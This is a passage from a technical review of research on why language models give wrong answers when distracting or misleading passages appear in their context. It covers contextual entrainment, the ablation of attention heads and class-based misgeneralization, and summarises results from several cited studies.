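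Instruction tuning seems to cause this preference. The base versions of the four open models all followed passages in the assistant's turn most often, but after tuning, three of the four followed those in the user's turn most often. Putting the passage in its own turn, rather than in the same turn as the question, raised the lure rate by 5 to 8 points in most models and by 22 in Mistral-7B. The gap between the user's and assistant's turns usually shrank with longer passages. The experiment used no true passages, so a tester would have to try out-of-scope text in both turns to find out whether the same holds for it.

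In *MisinfoBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted false answers in chat histories that averaged about 20 turns, then asked valid questions. GPT-4o answered truthfully 95.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 71.4%, and the open models between 14% and 38%. Oddly, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored higher (38%) than the 72-billion-parameter version (33%). GPT-4o also judged the answers, but the researchers report that comparisons with human experts and a second judge model supported its verdicts.

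### Tests on more recent models

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence on factual recall. They generated ten 10,000-token blocks of made-up words and put them before short factual questions from the SimpleQA Verified set. Each model answered each question 20 times without a block and 20 times with one. Most models used no reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b and Gemini used as little as their settings allowed.

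Averages can hide lost answers, because some questions become easier while others become harder. The researchers therefore report the average size of the change per question regardless of direction, less the amount expected from chance, and call it instability. Instability is gains plus losses, and the change in average accuracy is gains minus losses, so

losses = (instability − change in average accuracy) ÷ 2

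Dividing the average loss by the original accuracy gives a rough share of correct answers lost. For GPT-5.5, the average loss is (2.4 + 0.9) ÷ 2, or about 1.7 points out of 50.0, which is 3%. The last column of the table shows the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The researchers used half of the runs to pick these questions and the other half to measure the loss.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Correct answers lost | Loss on the worst tenth (points) |
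|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 3% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3 | 3% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.4% | −0.7 | 3.1 | 6% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 15% | 32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.5% | −0.4 | 4.7 | 13% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 20% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.1% | −0.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5% | −2.0 | 7.0 | 13% | 38 |

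Mistral Large 3's accuracy falls by less than two points, but it loses about a fifth of its correct answers and gets right some questions it had missed. GPT-5.5's answers are much more stable. The made-up words don't suggest any particular answer, so none of these errors is a switch to a lure, and we can infer little from the figures about how the same models would respond to a true passage about the wrong year.

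Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages, random tokens and a chat history of 20 other questions and answers. The chat history caused the most instability, probably because it resembled the task. On a multiple-choice exam, as few as ten made-up tokens had a measurable effect. More text increased the effect in GPT-5.4, while the loss on GPT-5.5's worst-affected questions stopped growing after 100 tokens. Knowing which questions one model answered worse with added text was almost no help in predicting which ones another model would answer worse.

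Length alone need not make recent models less accurate on very long prompts. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning over networks of linked items in long prompts. As prompts grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy stayed at 38–44%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. The type of filler had no clear effect either.

None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading public models of late 2026, and there seems to be no published lure rate for any of them. The attention measurements come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the comparison of user and assistant turns used models from 2024. The large drops reported in *Lost in the Noise* were in models from 2025. It is not yet known whether true, related passages still displace well-learned facts in the answers of today's leading models.

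### Reasoning and tool use

All seven models in *Lost in the Noise* reason before answering, so reasoning does not remove the problem. Lee and colleagues found that when the added text was more similar to the question, models reasoned for longer and were right less often. Longer added text didn't lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that the models used the extra reasoning to check text that looked relevant. Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning with such text present often lowers accuracy. But harder questions may cause both longer reasoning and more errors.

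Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and found that it helps, at least against meaningless text. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-5.4 was much steadier with a low level of reasoning than with none, but going from medium to high did not further reduce the loss on the worst-affected questions. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability from 3.1 to 1.7 points on SimpleQA Verified, and by more on the exam, from 4.3 to 1.3. A model can recheck a calculation by reasoning, but reasoning helps less when it misremembers a fact. CatAttack, a 2025 study, made reasoning models fail more often by adding irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, but it tested only math problems.

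Lee and colleagues turned their reasoning models into agents, which plan several steps and call tools such as a search function and a calculator. The agents scored higher than the same models without tools when the prompt contained only the task, but lower when it also contained random documents, random chat or hard negatives. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs, carry a mistaken idea from one step into the next, and run further searches based on it, which bring in more unhelpful text. They used a single agent library and did not test these explanations separately.

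A tester can check agents by recording every tool output, since each becomes context for the next step. Suppose an agent searches for California's 2015 minimum wage, receives the 2016 page and answers "$10". The tester can rerun the task from that step twice, replacing the page first with the gold passage and then with neutral text of the same length. If the agent is right both times, the page caused the error. If it is right only with the gold passage, it may not have known the answer at that point, and the tester needs to repeat the closed-book check with the agent's full instructions in the prompt.

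## First cause: words in the context become more likely in the answer

Contextual entrainment is a rise in a word's logit merely because the word appeared earlier in the context. Niu and colleagues discovered and named it. It is the first and simplest of three mechanisms that researchers have proposed to explain context-induced false answers.

### Four kinds of text before a question

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from LRE, a collection of simple facts such as capitals, currencies and the colors of fruit. One question asks what color mangoes are on the inside, and the correct answer is orange. Before each question they placed one of four texts:

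- **Related.** A true fact of the same kind about something else, such as "On the inside, bananas are white."
- **Irrelevant.** A true fact of a different kind, such as the capital of Canada.
- **Random.** A single word drawn from a large sample of American English, such as "Promotion".
- **Counterfactual.** A false version of the related fact, such as the claim that bananas are green on the inside.

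The related texts are out of scope. The counterfactual texts are false and also out of scope, because the question is about mangoes. *MisleadQA* lacks this combination.

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, one of them instruction-tuned. For each prompt, they measured the logits of the word in the text and of the correct answer, and compared them with the logits of the same two when the model was given only the question. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

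| Text before the question | Logit of the word in the text | Its probability | Logit of the correct answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.9 → 13.0 | 0.5% → 3% | 16.7 → 17.5 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.1 → 8.0 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.7 → 15.5 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.2 → 7.2 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 16.7 → 15.5 | 38% → 34% |

In all three settings, the word's logit rises by 4 to 5. A rise of 4 multiplies a word's probability by e⁴, or about 55, relative to any word whose logit stays the same. Across the five models, the word's average probability rose 10- to 100-fold after irrelevant and random texts. It rose only four- to sevenfold after related texts, but it started much higher.

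No fact about mangoes or bananas can explain why "Promotion" becomes more likely, so Niu and colleagues conclude that the effect is mechanical. Meaning still affects the size of the effect, because false statements raised the probability of their word more than true ones did in every model. Random words are good evidence that entrainment exists, but they are unlikely to cause many false answers, because their average probability stayed below 1% in all five models. A related text, by contrast, supplies a word that could pass for an answer.

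### How entrainment differs from induction

Researchers already knew of a copying behavior called induction, which requires a repeated cue. If a text contains A followed by B, and the cue A appears again later, the model tends to continue with B. This happens even with nonsense text. After reading "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", a model predicts "struction".

Entrainment can make a word more likely even when the question doesn't repeat the text that came before that word. When "Promotion" stands alone before a question about mangoes, for example, the question contains no such repeat. With related texts, entrainment is harder to separate from induction. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the word "is" comes before "Tokyo" and again just before the answer, so induction and entrainment both make "Tokyo" more likely. A rise measured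 with related texts may therefore be partly due to induction.

*The Intrusion Pathway* describes a test that separates induction from entrainment. In five open-weight models, the researchers chose the ten attention heads that copied earlier words most strongly. They then replaced only the first occurrence of the cue, so that A B … A became C B … A. The heads kept 7–26% of their support for B, while heads chosen for induction kept between −1% and 4%. Some copying therefore happens without a cue, but most of these heads' copying depended on one. The researchers note that a single head can do both, so induction and entrainment are two behaviors rather than two groups of heads.

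### When the rise changes the answer

The lead is the correct answer's logit minus the lure's. A passage changes it as follows:

lead with the passage = lead without it + change in the correct answer's logit − change in the lure's logit

For questions about capitals, Niu and colleagues report that the lure's logit in Llama-3.1-8B rises from 8.75 to 12.99 after a sentence about another country's capital. The correct answer's logit also rises, from 19.51 to 20.68. The lead therefore shrinks:

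10.76 + 1.17 − 4.24 = 7.69

At these average logits, the odds of the correct answer against the lure fall from about 47,000:1 to about 2,200:1. The lure's average rank among all tokens rises from 1,757th to 38th, but the correct answer stays first on every test question. The passage reduced the correct answer's lead by 3.07 logits, which would have changed the model's answer only on a question where the initial lead was about 3 logits or less.

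Other kinds of question start with much smaller leads. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average over all questions of each kind when the context includes a related text.

| Question | Lead without the text | Change in correct answer | Change in lure | Lead with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 10.9 | +1.6 | +4.5 | 8.1 |
| Currency | 9.7 | +0.5 | +4.5 | 5.7 |
| Company headquarters | 9.0 | +0.3 | +5.7 | 3.6 |
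| Language | 6.5 | +3.5 | +3.9 | 6.2 |
| Continent of a landmark | 5.7 | −0.1 | +3.7 | 1.8 |
| Constellation of a star | 5.7 | −1.2 | +3.6 | 0.9 |
| Outside color of a fruit | 3.1 | 0.0 | +0.6 | 2.5 |
| Inside color of a fruit | 2.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 | 1.0 |

With the text present, the odds favor the correct inside color of a fruit by only about 2.7 to 1 on average, so the lure must be more likely than the correct answer on many individual questions. The text's effect on the lure is also small here, because "white" was already a likely answer to a question about the color of a fruit. There are few common colors and few continents, so any one of them is a plausible answer before the model reads a passage. There are many cities, so one taken from a fact about another country starts out much less likely than the correct city. This helps explain why the sentence about Japan was enough to make the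 model place Greece in Asia.

Leads also tend to be smaller on facts the model answers less reliably. Without any added text, Llama-3.1-8B's first choice matched the reference answer on 94% of questions about capitals, but only 49% about the inside color of fruit, 42% about continents and 22% about constellations. Some mismatches are harmless, since the reference color for apples is red and the model may answer green. Others are real errors that no passage caused. A tester who kept only the questions the model reliably answers correctly would discard many of those with the smallest leads and would see fewer flips, as happened with *MisleadQA*'s stricter check.

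### Why a parallel fact can help

A related text raised the average probability of the correct answer from 39% to 47% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 27% to 43% in its instruction-tuned version. It also reduced the correct answer's lead over the lure, from 7.8 to 4.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both can happen because the lure is only one of many possible wrong answers.

Niu and colleagues give the example "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations include "love" and "football", both reasonable endings. After a sentence saying that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the top continuations become "Spanish", "Spain" and the first part of "Castilian". The parallel fact indicates that the sentence should end with the name of a language, so "Spanish" becomes more likely and "love" and "football" become less likely. "Russian" also becomes more likely, but its initial probability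 was too low for it to overtake "Spanish".

Whether a parallel fact helps or harms therefore depends on which wrong answer was most likely without it. If that answer was of the wrong kind, the fact helps by making such answers less likely. If it was another continent, the fact mainly makes one wrong continent more likely. Averages for other relations fit this account. The probability of the correct answer rose from 19% to 51% for currencies and from 23% to 56% for languages, but fell from 36% to 28% for the continent of a landmark.

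However, part of the benefit for languages must have another source. Irrelevant facts also raised the correct language from 23% to 56%, although they don't indicate that the answer should be a language. Any plain factual statement may make a factual continuation more likely, and so make "love" less likely. A random word gave no such benefit, and irrelevant facts didn't help with currencies.

### Searching for the heads responsible

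Only attention heads can carry a word from the passage to the position of the answer, so some of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads must produce entrainment. Testing them one at a time could miss heads that work together or that stand in for one another. There are also far too many combinations to try. Niu and colleagues instead let an optimization procedure choose a set of heads to switch off:

1. Each head gets one adjustable number, which determines how likely the procedure is to switch it off.
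2. At each step, the procedure adds random noise to the numbers and converts each one into a yes-or-no decision, called a mask, on whether to switch the head off.
3. The model runs with those heads off on questions that follow a distracting sentence.
4. The procedure computes a loss, a score that it tries to make as small as possible, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. The model's own weights never change.
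5. After up to 500 passes through the training questions, the researchers choose the version that combines a large lead with few masked heads, and test it on questions held back from the search.

A yes-or-no decision has no slope, so the procedure can't tell from the decision itself which way to adjust a head's number. It gets around this by using a smooth version of the mask when it calculates the adjustments. The loss has two parts:

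loss = (lure's logit − correct answer's logit) + λ × average probability that a head is switched off

The first part rewards a larger lead. The second is a sparsity term, which discourages switching off heads that make no difference. Niu and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 1. Because the term averages over all 1,024 heads, switching off one more head adds only about 0.001 to the penalty, so even a tiny gain in lead is enough to justify switching it off. The final choice among versions is much stricter, with a penalty of 0.1 for each head switched off.

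For capitals, the search found 36 heads (3.5% of the total), which Niu and colleagues call entrainment heads. The table shows the average effect of switching them off.

| | No added sentence, heads on | Added sentence, heads on | No added sentence, heads off | Added sentence, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Lure's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
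| Lead | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Lure's average rank | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The added sentence raises the lure's logit by 4.24 with the heads on and by 0.14 with them off. With the heads off, the parallel sentence still raises the correct answer's logit by 1.72, slightly more than before. Switching off these heads therefore removes almost all of the copying without reducing the boost to the correct answer, which suggests that the two effects depend on largely different parts of the model.

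The heads do more than copy words from the prompt. In one example, the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" comes before a question about the capital of Nigeria. The model still ranks "Abuja" first, but "Berlin" comes second, 0.86 logits behind, and "Moscow" comes fourth. With the heads turned off, "Berlin" drops to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. "Berlin" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the heads must have raised its rank through its association with Germany.

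The final lead of 13.20 is larger than the 10.76 the model had without any added sentence, because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows and doesn't require the procedure to restore the original behavior. Switching off the heads widens the lead by 0.86 even when there is no sentence to copy from, so part of their effect is unrelated to context.

Searches on 15 relations found between 30 heads (for languages) and 110 heads (for which company made a product), and every search increased the lead on new questions. For the inside color of fruit, the search found 56 heads and increased the lead from 0.97 to 11.16. These heads seem distinct from the intrusion heads discussed later, since *The Intrusion Pathway* reports that its entrainment set contains none of the twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads.

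### The cost of switching them off

Niu and colleagues checked whether Llama-3.1-8B could still do other tasks without the 36 heads for capitals. On ten subjects from a multiple-choice exam, its average score fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. On simple tasks that it had to learn from examples in the prompt, such as correcting scrambled words and translating words into French, it lost at most about 3 points. They describe the loss as small to negligible.

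That is fair on average, but accuracy on some individual relations changed a lot. Averaged over the 15 relations, the model's first choice matched the reference answer on 56% of questions with the heads on and 55% with them off. But accuracy on the country of a landmark fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy on languages rose from 37% to 60%. Niu and colleagues consider first-choice accuracy unstable because several answers may be right, so they prefer to check whether a correct answer is among the model's top three or top ten tokens. Their top-three figures aren't reliable evidence here because, with the heads off, they are identical to the top-ten figures for all 15 relations, which is probably a copying error. On the top-ten measure, accuracy fell most on the continent of a landmark, from 97% to 83%.

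### Are the heads specific to one relation?

Niu and colleagues found a different set of entrainment heads for each relation, so they concluded that these heads are specific to a relation or task. If so, switching them off would require knowing in advance what kind of question the model will be asked.

Niu and colleagues' own repeated searches weaken this argument. They ran the search for capitals five more times and found between 60 and 96 heads each time, but any two runs shared only 32–55% of their combined heads. That overlap is far more than the 3–5% expected by chance. Still, because results vary this much for the same relation, finding different heads for different relations is weak evidence of specialization. They suggest that the model has backup heads that can take over from one another.

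A better test is to switch off the heads for one relation and measure the effect on another. Niu and colleagues did this with the 36 heads for capitals. On average across the 14 other relations, switching off these heads increased the lead by about 53% as much as switching off each relation's own heads. The figure was 98% for the largest city in a country and 24% for the tool used for a task.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, made this comparison systematically. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 types of relation in four families:

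- associations, such as a country and its capital;
- attributes, such as an object and its color;
- parts and wholes, such as a wheel and a car;
- categories, such as a sparrow and birds.

Every question followed a true fact of the same type in the same wording. A question qualified only if, without the fact, the model preferred the correct answer to the lure, and adding the fact reduced that lead by at least 0.5. Of 2,280 test prompts, 1,722 qualified.

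For each type they ran a search much like Niu and colleagues' and took the 80 highest-ranked heads. They also ran a search on a mixture of all the types, which gave 80 shared heads. They measured success by recovery:

recovery = increase in the lead from switching off the heads, with the passage present ÷ decrease in the lead that the passage had caused

A recovery of 1 means that the lead returns to where it was without the passage. Recovery can exceed 1, as it does in the figures for capitals from Niu and colleagues. The passage reduced the lead by 10.76 − 7.69 = 3.07, and switching off the heads increased it by 13.20 − 7.69 = 5.51, so the recovery is 5.51 ÷ 3.07, or about 1.8. The heads had also been reducing the lead for other reasons, so switching them off raised it above its level without the passage. A recovery of 1.8 doesn't mean that the model answers better than it did without the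 passage.

Small denominators also inflate the measure. If a passage costs only 0.5 logits and switching off the heads adds 2, the recovery is 4.

| Heads switched off (80 in each case) | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Shared, from the mixture of all types | 1.46 |
| Specific to the type of question | 1.40 |
| From a mixture of types in the same family | 1.31 |
| Same family, excluding the shared heads | 0.96 |
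| Random | −0.09 |

The shared heads recovered as much as the specific ones, doing better on attributes and categories and slightly worse on the other two families. With the passage present, they increased the lead by an average of 4.90 logits. Zheng and Shi list a "clean harm" of −0.99 for the same heads, which appears to mean that the lead grew by about 1 logit without a passage. Subtracting this leaves a gain of about 3.9, close to the average loss the passages had caused. On this reading, the shared heads roughly cancel the passage's effect, and the part of their recovery above 1 mostly reflects a general widening of the lead.

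On average, a specific set contains about 33 of the 80 shared heads, compared with about 6 expected by chance. This is better evidence than the figure Zheng and Shi stress, which is that 75 of the shared heads appear in at least one of the 19 specific sets. Nineteen random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of any given 80. Heads chosen only because many specific searches found them had a recovery of 1.35, compared with 0.08 for heads that few searches found.

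The heads are still partly specialized. Heads found on the same type of relation increased the lead by 4.72 logits, heads from another type in the same family by 3.16, and heads from a different family by 2.80. Heads from a different family thus gave about 59% of the gain from a relation's own heads, close to the 53% in Niu and colleagues' data. Tests on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the same order. The two papers' measurements therefore agree more closely than their conclusions. Llama-3.1-8B has a common group of heads that copy words for many kinds of question, and others that matter more for particular kinds.

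Turning off the shared heads also harmed factual recall less than turning off the 80 heads specific to capitals. On questions without a passage, the model had the right answer among its top three tokens 82.9% of the time with all heads on, 84.1% without the shared heads, and 72.3% without the capital-specific heads. Most of the drop to 72.3% came from questions about constellations, where accuracy fell from 86% to 42%. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation picks up heads that help recall facts, whereas a search on many relations tends to find heads that consistently copy. Turning off the shared heads did lower top-ten accuracy from 67% to 61% on a task that required the model to learn made-up pairings from the prompt.

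Setting a head's output to zero is a crude test, because the head never produces such an output in normal use. Zheng and Shi therefore also replaced the shared heads' outputs at the answer's position with the same heads' outputs from a run without the passage. On 100 prompts, this recovered 60% of the lost lead, compared with 6.5% for rarely found heads. The shared heads thus carry much of the passage's influence, but setting their outputs to zero has a larger effect partly because it also disables their other functions.

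### Larger models and whole sentences

Whether entrainment increases or decreases with model size depends on the text. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it in seven Cerebras-GPT models, an open-weight family from 2023. They used the same four kinds of text, except that their false statement is about the subject of the question, so it counts as a false passage. For example, "The capital of Germany is Munich" comes before a question about Germany's capital.

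| Text | Lure's rise, 111 million parameters | Lure's rise, 13 billion | Lead with the text, 111 million | Lead with the text, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 9.7 | 2.3 | −5.5 | +1.0 |
| Related | 7.1 | 3.9 | −4.1 | +4.4 |
| Irrelevant | 3.0 | 4.6 | +3.3 | +6.0 |
| Random | 0.8 | 2.0 | +5.5 | +8.2 |

In larger models, false and related texts increase the lure's likelihood less, while irrelevant and random texts increase it more. The same is true in the older Pythia family. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at filtering out statements that conflict with what they learned in training, and that a random word contains no such statement to filter out.

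They conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant text. Such text does raise the lure's logit more in larger models, but the last two columns show that this larger rise doesn't make errors more likely. Larger models have learned the answers better, so the correct answer starts further ahead of the lure. With every kind of text, its lead is bigger in the largest model than in the smallest. After a related fact, the lure is ahead by an average of 4.1 logits in the smallest model, while the correct answer is still ahead by 4.4 in the largest.

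Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to 26 models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat the whole sentence it has just read. For example, they placed "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and scored that same sentence as a possible reply. The score is the average change per token:

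sentence entrainment = average log-probability of the sentence's tokens with the passage − the same average without it

Across the six models studied closely, the natural log-probability per token rose by 2.02 on average for true statements about another subject, making each token about e^2.02, or 7.5, times as probable. At that rate, a seven-token sentence would become about 1.4 million times as probable, though from a very small starting probability.

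This measure doesn't separate entrainment from induction. It scores each token as if the model had already repeated the ones before it. Once the reply contains "Paris is part", the model can match those words to the same words in the prompt and copy the one that follows, so induction probably contributes much of the score after the first token.

Liu and Chu report that sentence entrainment declines with model size. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest they tested (32 billion), a modest drop for a 53-fold increase in size. Entrainment also fell with size for true facts, but it rose slightly for false statements about the subject of the question. Kukreja and colleagues found that it fell for such statements, probably because they scored only the false word.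 In "Tokyo is part of France", every word except the last would also fit a correct answer, so Liu and Chu's average over the whole sentence gives the false word little weight.

### How many lost answers entrainment explains

Liu and Chu also let the six models answer freely, which shows how much a change in logits affects actual answers. They ran a separate head search for each of 16 relations and formed a shared set from the heads that at least half of the searches selected. This set contained 2–4% of each model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models. The passage is a true statement about a different subject.

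| Heads switched off | Sentence entrainment | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Specific to the relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Liu and Chu's shared heads account for only about half of the entrainment, whereas Zheng and Shi's shared heads did as well as specific ones. The number of heads probably explains much of the difference. Liu and Chu's shared sets would amount to 20 to 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zheng and Shi's shared set recovered 0.21 with 20 heads, 0.72 with 40 and 1.46 with 80.

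Removing the specific heads almost eliminated entrainment but recovered only 1.4 of the 16.8 points of accuracy lost when the passage was added. Removing them also lowered accuracy without the passage, which shows that they help models recall facts. This damage offsets most of the benefit of reducing entrainment. Removing the shared heads gives a better estimate of that benefit, but it recovered only 3.8 points.

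The base version of Gemma-2-9B distorts these averages. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% with the passage, and switching off either set of heads raised it only to about 9%, so something other than copying must have caused most of its errors. The other five models' average accuracy fell from about 81% to 71%, and switching off the shared heads brought it back to about 75.5%, so halving entrainment recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

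Instruction tuning makes a bigger difference than switching off heads. In Liu and Chu's first set of tests, adding a true statement about another subject lowered average accuracy from 68% to 36% in the three base models, but only from 80% to 76% in the three instruction-tuned models. Most research on entrainment heads uses base models, while people mostly talk to tuned ones, so copying may cause fewer false answers in everyday use than the experiments on base models suggest.

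## Second cause: features of the passage are fitted to the kind of answer asked for

Copying can't explain every false answer that follows a passage, because some of the wrong words appear nowhere in the prompt. Given only "The original language of A Secret was", Llama-3 8B answers "French", which is right for the French film of that name. When the words "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" come first, it answers "Japanese", though the prompt mentions neither Japan nor its language. Contextual entrainment would favor words that are in the prompt, such as "Honda" or "Civic".

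Ziling Cheng, Meng Cao and colleagues propose an explanation in *Stochastic Chameleons*, which they call class-based misgeneralization. It has three steps:

1. The model works out from the question what class of answer should come next, in this case a language.
2. It selects a feature of something in the passage that suits this class. A Honda Civic has a type, a launch year and a country of origin, and only the country points to a language.
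3. It combines the two, so that "language" and "Japan" give "Japanese".

The model can also take the feature from the question, in which case "language" and "France" give "French". It answers incorrectly when the feature from the passage has more influence.

Changing only the passage changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. Llama-3 completes "The original language of A Hunting Accident was" with "Italian" after a statement that the composer Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera, and with "Japanese" after one about the Toyota Alphard.

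### The experiment

The researchers took 27,600 questions from ParaRel, a collection of simple facts written as sentences to complete. The questions cover 39 relations, such as a product's maker or a person's native language. The researchers placed one statement from another relation before each question, repeating this with up to 100 statements per relation. This produced about 106 million prompts, which they ran on the base versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

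The scoring uses only the most probable token that begins with a capital letter, and counts it as correct if it is part of the reference answer. For example, "New" counts as correct when the answer is New York. Because the scoring always takes a capitalized token as the answer, the model can't abstain.

To identify answers that come from the passage, the researchers compared the model's most probable answers with and without it. They call the question the query, and define two kinds of candidate:

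- A **context-based candidate** is among the top three answers with the passage, but not among the top ten without it.
- A **query-based candidate** is among the top three with the passage and also among the top ten without it.

After the Honda sentence, "Japanese" is context-based and "French" is query-based. An answer is context-driven if the model's first choice is a context-based candidate. The researchers acknowledge that this definition misses some of the passage's influence. In the example about Greece, "Asia" is almost certainly among the ten most probable continents without any passage, so it would count as query-based even though the sentence about Japan made it the model's first choice.

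### Why accuracy hides most of the changes

Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed. The table shows each type of change as a percentage of all prompts.

| | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the passage | 47.2% | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| Accuracy with it | 43.1% | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Answers that changed | 38.3% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
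| Right to wrong | 11.5% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrong to right | 7.4% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 19.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |

The net change in accuracy is smaller than the losses and gains behind it. Llama-3 lost 11.5 points from answers that went from right to wrong and gained 7.4 from answers that went from wrong to right, for a net loss of 4.1. Half of its changed answers replaced one wrong answer with another, so they did not affect accuracy.

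Context-induced false answers are those that changed from right to wrong when a passage was added. Llama-3 lost 24% of its correct answers this way, Mistral 23% and Pythia 27%. The researchers checked each question only once without a passage, so these shares include correct answers that were lucky guesses. Some answers also changed from wrong to right by luck, because a feature taken from the passage gives the right language when the passage and the question happen to share a country.

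A rise in accuracy can hide losses as well. On difficult science questions, Zhang and colleagues found that adding 10,000 tokens of made-up words raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 8.5 points, with an instability of 13.6 points. By the formula given earlier, the gains were about 11 points and the losses about 2.6. Their measure tracks only whether an answer is correct, so it would not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which make up half of all the changes in Llama-3's answers.

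### Do the new answers fit the hypothesis?

The researchers examined 500 randomly chosen context-based candidates by hand. A candidate fits the hypothesis if it reflects an identifiable feature of the passage and belongs to the class that the question asks for. "Danmark" has an identifiable source after a sentence about the Danish violinist Svend Asmussen. "Korea" also has one after a sentence about the musician Lee Jonghyun, but it is a country and the question asks for a continent. "Beach" has no apparent source in a sentence about Grant Green and jazz.

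Of the 500 candidates, 81.6% had an identifiable feature, 84.4% were of the right class, and 71.0% met both conditions. The overlap of 71.0% is only slightly more than the 69% expected if the two properties were unrelated. Among candidates with an identifiable feature, 87% were of the right class, compared with 73% of the others.

People can also find a link after the fact, since almost any person or product has a country. A statistical test partly answers this concern. For each class of answer, the researchers paired 100 passages with 100 questions and measured how closely each passage was tied to its candidate answer:

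association = log(probability of the passage and answer together ÷ (probability of the passage × probability of the answer))

A score of 0 means no association, and the average for Llama-3 was 3.9. If the logarithm is natural, the highest possible score with 100 passages is 4.6, and a score of 3.9 means that about half of an answer's appearances follow one passage. The researchers tested whether the average was above 0, but that test was easy to pass because they had paired each passage with an answer that it tended to produce. The size of the score is better evidence that the new answers depend on what the passage is about.

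Neither check separates the hypothesis from copying. The researchers treat copying as a special case of the hypothesis, as when "The mother tongue of Dominique Sanda is French" leads the model to give French as the original language of *Puss in Boots*. They report that copying is common when the passage contains a word of the right class, but give no rate. Seventeen of the 39 relations have places as answers, so a question that asks for a place often follows a statement that names one. Contextual entrainment must therefore account for part of the 71%.

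The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much the hypothesis explains. Llama-3's first choice was context-based in 25.8% of prompts. If 71% of those answers fit the hypothesis, they make up 18% of all prompts, or about half of the answers that changed. In another third of the changes, the model switched to an answer that was already in its top ten without the passage. The sample may not represent first choices well, because it also included second- and third-ranked candidates, which the model never gave as answers. The researchers also didn't report how many of the right-to-wrong changes fit the hypothesis, which is the number a tester would most want.

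### Evidence from inside the model

For the internal experiments, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts where the model's first choice was context-driven and 1,000 where it was query-based. Every prompt had both kinds of answer among the model's top three.

In Llama-3's intermediate predictions at the last position, class words such as "languages" scored higher than any specific answer in the lower layers, and specific answers began to rise around the middle layers. The scores of query-based candidates started to differ between the two sets of prompts around layer 14, and those of context-based candidates around layer 17. In the context-driven prompts, the context-based candidates had overtaken the query-based ones by layer 24. Single prompts can differ from this average. In another prompt about the Honda Civic, "English" replaced "languages" as the top prediction between layers 20 and 24, and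 "Japanese" took first place only at the end of the last layer.

This pattern supports the idea that the model settles on a class before an answer, though the comparison favors the class words. For questions about places, the researchers compared the highest score among 21 class words, including "country" and "city", with the score of a single candidate. A question about an "original language" also contains the class word itself. Class words scored about the same with and without the passage, which is more useful evidence. It suggests that forming the class is an ordinary step in answering and that the passage interferes later by supplying a feature.

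The researchers then traced where the features came from. They added random noise to the main words of either the passage or the question, then restored the model's internal values one at a time to see which candidate answer's probability recovered. Information about the question's subject began to form around layer 8, while information from the passage reached the last position from layer 17 onward. Both pathways were active in both sets of prompts, but at different strengths. In context-driven prompts, restoring a value on the passage's pathway favored its candidate by up to 2.28 in log-probability, compared with 1.10 for the question's pathway. In the other set, the maximums were 1.25 and 1.37.

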